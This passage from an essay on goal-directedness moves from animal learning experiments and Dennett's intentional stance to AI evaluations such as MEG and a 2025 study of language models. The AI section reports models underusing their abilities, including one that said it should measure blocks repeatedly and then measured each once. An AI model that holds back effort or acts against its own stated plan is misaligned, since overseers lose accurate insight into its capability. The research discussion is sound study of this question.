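The experiment's design rules out simpler explanations. Both groups had eaten both foods, learned the same response and been ill, so neither nausea nor a dislike of the box can explain the difference. Because no pellets came during the test, the rats couldn't learn from it that pressing produced something nasty. They had to combine their earlier knowledge that pressing brings these pellets with their later knowledge that the pellets are bad. A rat that pressed only because reward had strengthened the habit would have had no reason to slow down.

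Adams showed a year later that the same action can stop passing this test. He rewarded some rats for 100 presses and others for 500, then used illness to turn them against the food. The rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less than rats that still liked the food. Those with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it, even though they would have refused to eat the pellets. Before the illness, an observer could not have told from a single press whether a rat would press less once it disliked the food.

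Experiments on the brain support the idea that two processes can drive lever pressing. In 2004, Henry Yin and colleagues found that rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, remained sensitive to the food's value after training that made intact rats habitual. In 2005, they found that damage to the inner part made lightly trained rats press regardless of the food's value. Psychologists had posited the two processes to explain behaviour, and researchers guided by that idea found a difference in the brain.

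Repetition isn't the only factor, though. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats trained for a long time on two levers, each delivering a different food, stayed sensitive to the value of the food, while rats with similar training on one lever did not. Perhaps having to choose keeps an animal's attention on what each action brings.

### Does pressing make a difference?

To test the instrumental criterion, an experimenter changes how far the reward depends on the action. A common measure of this dependence is

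ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

Suppose a thirsty rat has a 5 per cent chance of water in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. Then ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.05. If the experimenter now also gives water in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to 0. Pressing still leads to water as often as before, but it no longer makes water more likely. L. J. Hammond ran an experiment of this design in 1980. The rats had been pressing steadily, but pressed much less once water became equally likely without a press.

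They may have been less thirsty, or too busy drinking. Dickinson and C. W. Mulatero controlled for this in 1989 by training rats on two levers that earned different foods and then giving one of the foods free. The rats reduced their pressing more on the lever that earned the free food. Thirst, hunger or lack of time should have reduced pressing on both levers equally.

In 1986, Wayne Hershberger built a runway in which a food bowl retreated twice as fast as a chick approached it, and came nearer when the chick backed away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl and did not learn to back away from it. Their running seems clearly directed at the food by Nagel's standards, but it fails Dickinson's instrumental criterion.

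Okasha thinks this criterion is too strict, as several philosophers have argued. An animal needs to learn what depends on what to reason "if I did this, I would get that", but it could act on something like a desire and a belief without being able to reason this way. The chick may want the food and take it to be in the bowl. But Davidson's pair includes a belief about the *action*, and if nothing in the chick links running to getting food, its desire gives it no reason to run. The two points are compatible if the chick has such a link but can't revise it. Passing the test is then good evidence that an animal acts on what it has learned about its action, while an animal that fails may just be bad at learning.

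Okasha prefers a vaguer criterion, on which behaviour is goal-directed in this sense when it is too flexible and complex for any explanation without beliefs and desires to be feasible. This criterion covers animals that are hard to test with a lever. Piping plovers, for example, pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and adjust the display to where the predator is and how it moves. Carolyn Ristau argued that the birds want to lead the predator away. But whether another explanation is "feasible" depends on how hard people have looked for one, whereas in a lever experiment the rat can press more or less than the experimenter expects.

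Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so he would not have accepted any of this as evidence of belief. Okasha gives such arguments little weight. He is right to do so if human action is partly caused by inner representations and rat brains resemble ours.

### Are people easier to turn into creatures of habit?

Adams's result in rats has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for two snacks, then let them eat one until they were tired of it. Volunteers who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which longer training failed to make people's responses habitual. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a preregistered joint study by four laboratories, which found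 no overall effect of the amount of training. In an exploratory analysis, training seemed to matter in people with less anxiety and stress, but that result needs its own test.

People may be able to override a habit when they have time to think. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this by having volunteers practise for days pressing a particular key for each symbol, then changing the correct key for some symbols. The volunteers responded correctly when they had time, but often pressed the old key when they had to respond within about half a second. So habits can form in the laboratory and stay hidden in a test that gives people time to correct themselves. This also limits what we can conclude when someone passes the goal criterion, because a person who stops working for an unwanted snack may have suppressed a habit.

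### How much does *Portia* plan?

*Portia* spiders, whose detours look planned, show how some evidence can count against an intentional explanation and other evidence can partly restore it. Okasha concludes from the spiders' rule about horizontal lines that they do no planning, and that explaining the detours by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic. But Butterfill and Sinigaglia cite evidence that the spiders use information about routes to their prey even after that information is no longer available around them, which suggests that representation may be involved. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson, spiders on a raised platform could see their prey and two routes, only one of which led to it. They had to climb down and lose sight of the prey before choosing a route, and they chose the right one more often than the wrong one.

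The findings don't conflict if the spider uses the simple rule while it is looking. It could follow the horizontal lines with its eyes from the platform, keep some trace of where they led, and set off accordingly. That trace would be an inner state, much less than a belief about the best way round but more than a response to whatever is in view. So "no planning" seems too strong a conclusion, though the detours still don't require anything like human foresight.

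### Habits that feel like decisions

Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, argues that we make the same mistake about ourselves. When a man who has ground coffee beans every morning for years walks into the kitchen, the sight of it sets off the whole coffee-making routine. If asked why he is reaching for the grinder, he says he wants coffee and needs to grind the beans first. Carruthers thinks this is false, and that the man has no goal of making coffee in mind, consciously or unconsciously. We notice such habits only when they misfire. For example, someone goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the light and finds himself brushing his teeth.

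Carruthers makes similar claims about skill and strong emotion. A serve at over 125 miles an hour reaches a tennis player in about half a second, roughly as long as he takes to become conscious of what he sees. He may say afterwards that he saw the spin and decided to hit across the court, but his trained movements were almost over before he could consciously have seen it. A hiker who bolts from a bear may say that she ran because she wanted to get to safety, but an automatic urge made her run. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers complains that philosophers of action study almost only actions done for reasons, partly because these illusions make other kinds of action hard to notice.

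If he is right, Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies to many more cases than Davidson thought. The man in the kitchen wants coffee and believes that grinding beans is the way to get it, but that desire and belief aren't why he is reaching for the grinder.

The toothbrushing example is more convincing than the coffee example, because in it the habit and the desire would lead to different actions. When they would lead to the same action, we can't tell from the man's own report or from Carruthers's description which one produced it. A 2011 study of cinema-goers by David Neal and colleagues comes closer to a test. They gave people either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn. People with weaker habits ate less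 of the stale kind. In another part of the study, people had to eat with their non-dominant hand, which disrupted the routine, and then even those with strong habits ate less of the stale popcorn.

The man's coffee-making can still be directed at coffee in the sense that interested Nagel or Hill and colleagues. If someone has moved the beans, he will look for them, and if he forgets to put in water, he has made a mistake. Carruthers can say that a desire takes over from habit when the man looks for the beans. That may be right, but the morning's behaviour as a whole can still be directed at the same outcome while different causes produce different parts of it.

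We could test the coffee case as Adams and Dickinson tested their rats. Suppose a doctor tells the man to give up coffee and he no longer wants any. If he still gets the grinder down the next morning, Carruthers is probably right about him. If he walks past it and makes tea, that is some evidence that he had been acting on a desire for coffee, unless the doctor's warning made him pay more attention than usual.

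## Can goals be real because they explain?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that wanting coffee consists in behaving, over a wide range of circumstances, in ways that other people can predict by supposing that you want coffee. If so, how a man behaves, and not only something inside him, can settle whether a desire for coffee is moving him when he reaches for the coffee grinder. On this view, the goal is both a pattern in what he does and something we posit to explain it.

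### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we find out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The intentional stance has four steps:

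1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a hungry cat has just seen a mouse run into a hole. The cat ought to believe that the mouse is in there and want to catch it, so we predict that the cat will wait by the hole. In general, we assume that an agent believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. We start with basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort, and we assume perfect rationality until the agent's behaviour forces us to assume less. If we attribute a false belief, we need to explain how the agent came to hold it, for example because somebody lied to it.

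Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy could have failed. If horoscopes predicted some people's behaviour, we could call them "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are no such people. So whether something has beliefs and desires is an objective matter, though we can discover it only by trying the strategy.

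### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends this combination with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which form broad stripes, but random errors made some dots the wrong colour. The share of wrong dots ranges from 1 per cent in the cleanest picture to half in the worst, which nobody could tell from a random scatter.

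Dennett uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to say when the stripes are really there. Under that definition, a series is random if no description of it is shorter than a list of its members. So for Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the list, even if no one has thought of that description.

Here is a smaller example, with 64 digits in groups of eight:

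11111111 00000000 11111011 00000000 11111111 00100000 11111111 00000000

Sending the digits one by one takes 64 bits, where a bit is a single choice between 0 and 1. But we could also send "runs of eight, starting with 1, except for the 22nd and 43rd digits". If the receiver knows what order the information comes in, this takes:

- 1 bit for the first digit;
- 6 bits for the length of the runs, which could be anything from 1 to 64;
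- 6 bits for the number of exceptions;
- 12 bits for the positions of the two exceptions, at 6 bits each.

That makes 25 bits, 39 fewer than the list. Each further exception adds 6 bits, so the description is still shorter than the list at eight exceptions in total (61 bits) but longer at nine (67 bits).

Nine exceptions wouldn't show that the pattern was unreal, because a better code may exist. In Dennett's pictures, picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits. Where a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send every dot. So his suggestion of listing the exceptions, taken literally, saves bits only for the cleanest picture. But correct dots are three times as common as wrong ones, and a code that exploits this needs only about 730 bits on average, plus a few to describe the stripes. The stripes therefore pass his test, though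 they save less than a fifth of the bits. When half the dots are wrong, no code can use the stripes to save anything.

Often we don't need an exact copy. The description "Runs of eight, starting with 1" takes only 7 bits and gets 62 of the 64 digits right. Someone who used it to bet on the digits would lose occasionally but still make a lot of money. Dennett thinks we do the same when we ascribe beliefs and desires, tolerating some wrong predictions in return for a very short description.

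### Why the pattern is easy to miss

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his discussion from dots to people. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each tick, a cell comes on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise goes off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

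One could in principle build a computer out of such cells and have it play chess. Someone who knew it was playing chess could predict the grid's future by working out the best move, while anyone else would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The chess prediction is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

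People's behaviour has the same feature. A woman who wants to catch a train may walk to the station, cycle, ring for a taxi or wake her brother and ask for a lift. These actions have little in common as bodily movements, but each is, as far as she knows, a way to get to the station. If we leave out what she wants and believes, we can't see what unites them.

Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the closing figure of the New York stock market days ahead by calculating the paths of particles. He thinks they would still be missing something if they didn't see us as having beliefs and desires. For example, they might not notice that if an investor couldn't have reached her broker by phone, she would have emailed and ended up with the same shares.

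The same words can both describe behaviour and explain it. "She is trying to get to the station" describes what her walking, cycling and phone call have in common, and it also explains why she is waking her brother.

### Is this the merger that Hill and his co-authors warn against?

Hill and colleagues object to defining goal-directedness by whatever is supposed to explain it. Their arguments count much less against Dennett than against Mayr or Woodfield, although he seems an obvious target because he ties having beliefs and desires to the success of explanations that mention them.

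One argument against defining goals by mechanism is that it prejudges what experimenters should find out. Dennett's view doesn't specify a mechanism. If "the weaverbird wants a nest" predicts the bird's behaviour well enough, it is true on his view whether the bird remembers, learns or reacts to one stick at a time.

Dennett's further pictures began as blurred bands, in which black dots were densest around five positions and thinned out on either side. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Edges gradually appeared, until the picture looked much like the noisy stripes, although no program had printed clean stripes. He thinks that selection can similarly bring behaviour close to what a rational agent would do, without any orderly process of reasoning behind it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only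 if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett allows that Fodor could be right, but argues that our success in predicting people doesn't show that he is.

Hill and colleagues also argue that we have to identify what needs explaining before we can judge an explanation. Dennett can partly meet this demand. An observer can film a weaverbird, record where every stick goes, and test whether someone who ascribes a want to the bird predicts its next move better than someone who doesn't. The observer can make this record without assuming the bird wants anything, and the prediction could fail. But the observer can't first find the pattern without ascribing a want and then discover that a want explains it, because on Dennett's view finding this pattern *is* finding the want.

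If we identify wanting a nest with a pattern in the bird's behaviour, the want can't also explain why the behaviour has that pattern. It can explain why the bird fetched a particular stick, by showing how the act fits in with the rest. To find out why weaverbirds behave like this at all, we still have to study their brains, learning and evolution. So Dennett gives a reasoned identification and doesn't make the mistake that Hill and colleagues describe. Someone would make that mistake if they went on to infer that the bird contains a state specifying the finished nest.

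### Two accounts of Ella

A more serious worry is that two people may ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same person and predict her behaviour equally well. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella thinks and wants. The accounts agree in outline but sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown has been wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster, and Jones has made other mistakes. Brown now predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

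Dennett says that even if Brown turns out to be right, this need not show that Brown's account was better. Jones can treat the failure as an error of the kind he always expected to make, just as Brown did with the lobster. If both do well in the long run, and neither can learn anything from the cases in which the other wins, then both have found real patterns, and no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really wants.

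Davidson accepted a milder version of this. He compared rival accounts of someone's beliefs to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, because Brown and Jones disagree about what will happen, while switching temperature scales never changes a prediction. He adds that an interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for example if defending it requires claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

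The more often such ties occur, the more they damage the case that goals are real. Experiments can break many of them. "The rat wants the pellets" and "the rat presses out of habit" may predict the same presses until the experimenter makes the pellets repellent. Dennett allows that in many cases one interpretation will eventually do better, but insists that this needn't always happen. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with him that when no evidence settles which of two beliefs an animal has, we shouldn't suppose that one of them must be the right answer. Tugby would presumably object that a baby's cry in the night was for milk or for a cuddle, even if nobody can tell which. But someone could accept that there is no definite answer about the baby and still hold that there is one about the rat, since an experiment can separate the two explanations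 of its behaviour.

### Predictions and causes

A falling barometer helps us predict a storm but doesn't cause it, and the desires we ascribe might likewise help us predict behaviour without causing it. Dennett says that readers who took him to deny that beliefs have causal powers misunderstood him. In his view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York would come to believe that lunch was free. Changing what the sign means to passers-by would affect the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering.

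The example is more convincing than the general claim. A predictive pattern alone can't establish a causal power. A barometer's falling needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. The sign is different because we can change its meaning and see what happens to the crowd.

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, states this sort of condition more exactly. A mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if both of these are true:

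1. Without the mental state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With the mental state, the person would also have performed it in other, similar circumstances.

When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, her intention to do so meets both conditions. The exact state of her neurons apparently fails the first, since a slightly different pattern of firing would have raised her arm too. List concludes that mental states can explain actions better than brain states do, even though the brain implements those mental states.

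The man with the coffee grinder shows why prediction isn't enough. We can predict his mornings well by supposing that he wants coffee, but if he acts from habit, as Carruthers thinks, the desire fails the first condition. Dennett could reply that supposing this wasn't a good way to predict his behaviour, because the predictions would go wrong as soon as he stopped liking coffee. That seems right, but it means we may have to create unusual circumstances to tell whether a goal is real.

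### The thermostat's beliefs

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He finds this way of explaining behaviour useful even for clams, and for lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". He accepts that the thermostat has only a few crude beliefs and thinks it differs from us in degree. Many critics think this shows that his test is too easy to pass.

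Bennett proposes a stricter condition, the unity condition. We may ascribe beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We don't need to say that it wants food, because a single stimulus and a single movement cover every case. Another animal might dig, climb or lie in wait at different times, in response to many different sights and smells. If these occasions have in common only that the animal can do something to get food, we have to mention food to describe them together. That entitles us to say that it wants food and thinks it can get some.

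Animals make mistakes, so Bennett relaxes the condition to include surroundings that are relevantly similar, given the animal's senses, to ones where it could get food. A predator that pounces on a rustling leaf can therefore still be after food.

The thermostat fails the test, because "it closes the switch when the temperature drops below 65 degrees" covers everything it does. Bennett thinks Dennett often relies on something like the unity condition but never makes it an official part of his view. Dennett's own test of a shorter description also suggests that the thermostat fails, because although its behaviour has a real pattern, describing it in terms of a belief and a desire takes more words than describing the switch.

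List similarly ascribes agency only where this explains a system's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. He excludes the thermostat. He also excludes a chess computer, because we can describe it as a rule that assigns one next position to each board position. The chess computer is a harder case than he suggests, because writing out that rule position by position would be completely impractical, and the short way to state it is to say which positions the computer ranks as better.

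### When organisms have one purpose

Okasha thinks that evolutionary biologists capture a real pattern when they write about what a honeybee "wants", even though they aren't ascribing a mind to it. When they replace "the function of the meerkat's call is to warn others" with "the meerkat wants to warn others", they move from describing a particular trait to describing the whole organism. This commits them to the further assumption that the meerkat's various traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, which is usually to increase its fitness (roughly, its success in leaving descendants). Okasha calls this unity of purpose.

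The assumption can be false. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry genes on their X chromosome that destroy all sperm with a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm than others and gain nothing from the loss. The genes spread because every surviving sperm carries the X chromosome that contains them. The fly's other traits, such as its mating behaviour, promote its reproduction, so a biologist who treated the fly as a single agent with a single goal would not understand why its sperm are destroyed.

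An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. This makes a grazing sheep more likely to swallow the ant, and the fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. By day the ant forages in ways that help it survive. Okasha says it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals at once.

We can still explain each trait by what it is for, since the climb helps the fluke and the loss of sperm helps the X chromosome. But we can't explain all the traits together by what the ant or the fly "wants". In most species such conflicts are limited, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them among their genes, so Okasha thinks treating organisms as agents is more than an idle metaphor.

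The ant also shows how this kind of unity differs from Bennett's. We could predict the ant's evenings quite well by supposing that it wants to be at the top of a blade of grass, and it might look for another blade if we cut the first one down. Its climb could then be clearly directed at an outcome and still be disastrous for the ant. Conversely, a plant's traits may all serve its fitness without the plant wanting anything. So unity of purpose supports Dennett's claim that talk of goals can pick out something real in nature, but it doesn't show that the organism has desires.

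### Goals we can't do without

List gives a more direct argument that some agents really do have goals:

1. We explain why people vote, turn up for work and keep their promises by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals.
2. To stop doing so, we would have to explain human behaviour as we explain the motion of the planets or the spread of heat, and give up the approach that the human sciences now rely on.
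3. If a good explanation can't do without an assumption, that is evidence that the assumption is true. We believe in gravity, for example, because it explains so much.
4. So we have good evidence that people really are agents with goals.

Dennett sometimes makes the success of such explanations part of what it *is* to be an agent, while List treats it only as evidence of agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't part of the ability. List's view preserves the distinction Hill and colleagues want, since a goal remains something we posit and might be wrong about.

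The argument depends on what "can't do without" means. List suggests it may be enough that other explanations are too complicated to be practical. But then whether people have goals would seem to depend on how good we are at calculating, and Dennett's Martians could do without them. The point about the committee vote is a better basis. However fast the Martians calculate, they can't truly say that the woman's arm would have stayed down if her neurons had fired slightly differently. To say what made the difference, they have to mention something less specific than the exact state of her brain, and her intention is the obvious candidate.

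The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a description of people so much better than ours that we will stop talking about beliefs and desires. Dennett replies that a description of the brain would certainly predict more, but might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use. This is a good reason to go on talking about beliefs and desires, but not to think that they exist. Dennett points out that scientists often use convenient assumptions they know to be false. Engineers use Newton's mechanics in place of Einstein's, and economists suppose that traders are perfectly rational and perfectly informed.

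Even if economists couldn't do without the assumption that traders are perfectly informed, nobody would conclude that such traders exist. So indispensability can't support every part of a useful explanation equally. We can change one assumption at a time and see what happens to the predictions. Many may hardly change if we suppose that traders know most prices but not all. But if traders don't care whether they make money, we no longer have any reason to expect them to buy when prices are low.

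## What do measures of goal-directedness in AI systems measure?

Dennett held that we are entitled to ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps us predict it. AI researchers have tried to turn this idea into a measurement, partly because they worry that a capable system might pursue a goal nobody intended. One informal proposal is that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains it better than rival hypotheses, such as a list of simple rules. We would judge each explanation by its accuracy, its simplicity and how much it predicts. If adding a few words about a goal makes our predictions much more accurate, the behaviour is strongly goal-directed.

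This comparison does not depend on what happens inside the system. If an engineer found that a robot's program had nothing to do with pursuing a goal, we could still use the goal to predict the robot's movements as briefly and accurately as before. The proposal is therefore about how well a goal explains behaviour, and someone who accepts it can call the robot goal-directed without supposing that anything inside it specifies an outcome.

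Incompetent agents are a problem for this proposal. Suppose a wasp flies into a sugar-water trap and drowns. "It wants to be in the trap" predicts this better than "it wants sugar", since a wasp that was good at getting sugar would have stayed out. By the same reasoning, a weak chess player who loses most games seems to want to lose. We could repair the explanation by adding the agent's limitations. If the wasp can't tell a trap from a ripe plum, wanting sugar explains why it flew in. But each added limitation makes the explanation longer, and if we invent enough false beliefs, we can make almost any goal fit almost any behaviour.

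### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a formal version of Dennett's idea, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They represent a possible goal by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and ask how well we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is optimising that function. In slightly simplified notation, their definition is

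MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln π\*(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The terms mean the following:

- *d* is a choice, *s* is whatever the choice can depend on, and *n* is the number of options.
- π\* is a model of how a system with this goal would behave. It gives the probability of each choice in each situation.
- Σ adds up the system's decisions, and E is the average over the situations it meets and the choices it actually makes.
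- "max" means that we use whichever permitted π\* predicts those choices best.

This is a measure of goal-directedness because of the models it permits. For every average level of utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues allow only the most random behaviour that reaches it. The only assumption in such a model is how well the system does by the goal in question. Subtracting ln(1/*n*) compares the model with pure guessing.

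In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Each permitted model says that the mouse goes to the cheese with some fixed probability, whichever side it is on. The best model uses the mouse's true probability, *p*, so the score is

ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

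For a mouse that goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.693 − 0.095 − 0.230, or about 0.37 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.69 |
| 10 per cent | 0.37 |
| 50 per cent (random) | 0 |
| 60 per cent | 0.02 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 |
| Always | 0.69 |

The top score of 0.69 nats equals one bit, which is how much shorter our description of each choice becomes if we know where the cheese is and that the mouse always goes there. Dennett's test of a shorter description would give the same result. The score measures more than predictability, since a mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable but scores 0 because it finds the cheese only half the time.

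MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse that consistently avoids the cheese the same score as one that always goes to it. They defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and constant failure is no more likely to be accidental than constant success. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can give negative scores to behaviour that does worse than chance. That would distinguish avoiding from pursuing, but it would also give the weak chess player a negative score for the goal of winning.

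Because the models cover every level of success, a mouse can get a positive score without reaching the cheese every time. But the score still depends heavily on competence. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want the cheese as much as any other mouse but score only 0.02 because it reaches the cheese 60 per cent of the time.

### Which goal gets the score?

If we don't know a system's goal, we can try many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to get from one corner to another without being blown over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for the official goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour would now succeed and success was weaker evidence of aiming at it. The highest score over all the goals they tried stayed high, because the agent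 was heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its path better.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we count a system's own actions as outcomes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model (a program that produces text) against its own text would not be very insightful. If a system is pursuing an outcome we didn't think to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

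For these reasons they treat a score as the *evidence* that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and they say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. They are more cautious than Dennett, for whom reliable and extensive prediction is all there is to having beliefs and desires. On either view, MEG measures how well attributing a goal explains behaviour. Its causal model represents how the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but includes nothing that stands for a want inside the mouse.

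### Unable or unwilling?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate what a system can do from how fully it uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs would average 15 centimetres, and the model could average 17 if it measured the blocks as well as it can. It averages 16.5, which is 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres above random, so it scores 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks still scores 1 if it does as well as it can, so this measure avoids the problem of the wasp.

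To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on parts of a task separately. The blocks were simulated, 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful model would measure several times and take the average. There were four main tasks:

- build the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks;
- given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height;
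- build those two towers, although one action in five is replaced by a random one and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear;
- do all of this without being told the heights.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but both seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower.

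A model's score depended on how well it did relative to its abilities, not just on its success rate. None of the models built the two equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when it had nothing else to do, but no better than the others in the larger task, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some reason to think that the measure picks out a stable feature of each model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many domains.

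The scores may also be too high to be very useful for comparing later models. An online comment, *GDM paper*, calls the test mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70. It also points out that the test works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts.

Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as unwillingness, but they measure a pattern in behaviour, the difference between what a model does with part of a task and what it does with the whole. Unwillingness is one explanation of that pattern, and they give evidence against some others. The models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together, and the length of the text they had to handle didn't account for the drop. But a model could also be trying equally hard throughout and be worse at measuring when it has other things to keep track of. Conversely, a model that made equally little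 effort on the parts and the whole would score 1. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones.

Researchers tried to change the motivation directly by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Performance rose with the first instruction and fell with the second, though even the encouraged model did much less well than it could have. This somewhat resembles making a rat's food unattractive to see whether the rat presses a lever less. But the model may have learned from human writing that people who are told not to bother do careless work, and it could imitate them without wanting anything. The experiment also concerns only the goal in the instructions, and a model trained to give short answers may be pursuing brevity at the expense of that goal.

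Other tests describe behaviour in terms that refer to inner states. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades how stable a system's purpose is when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The test grades behaviour, but its lowest grade is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." A system could be easy or hard to distract whether or not it represents its goal. The grade therefore combines an observable result with a claim about the system's insides that testers would need to check separately.

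### Is the score in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They begin with cases that are awkward for MEG. If there is no cheese, they say, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese, because no route is better than any other. If we replace the mouse with a stone, the stone can't move at all. If we replace the cheese with a black hole, the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes.

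MacDermott and colleagues have already answered part of this objection by proving that a system scores 0 for any goal its choices can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then the highest possible score, so technically all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but giving every behaviour a score of 0 hardly makes the measure too permissive. The black hole case also scores 0 if all that counts is whether the mouse ends up in it. Left and right are then equally good, so the only permitted model is a coin toss, and the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. As Rajcic and Søgaard say, formalising the case differently could change the result, for example if we also counted how soon the mouse fell in.

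The example of the missing cheese supports a better objection to MEG than the one drawn from it. Suppose someone has taken the cheese away and the mouse searches every corner where it used to be. The mouse is as clearly looking for cheese as a salmon is heading for a stream that has dried up, but the mouse's score for getting cheese is 0. We could test whether cheese is its goal by putting the cheese back and watching what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the circumstances in this way might separate true goals from spurious ones, but MEG as defined covers only the circumstances in which the system is observed.

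The measure of Everitt and colleagues treats the stone and the black hole differently, giving neither a score. Full ability and random choice lead to the same result, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measure could cope with these cases, since it takes the agent's abilities into account. Giving no score seems reasonable for a stone, which has no opportunity to try or to hold back.

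### Cheese, this cheese, or cheese now?

A more serious problem is how precisely to specify a goal. Is the mouse after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or a full stomach? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how we could tell a goal with a given list of conditions from the same goal with one more condition, and they think precise enough definitions would be impractical outside toy examples.

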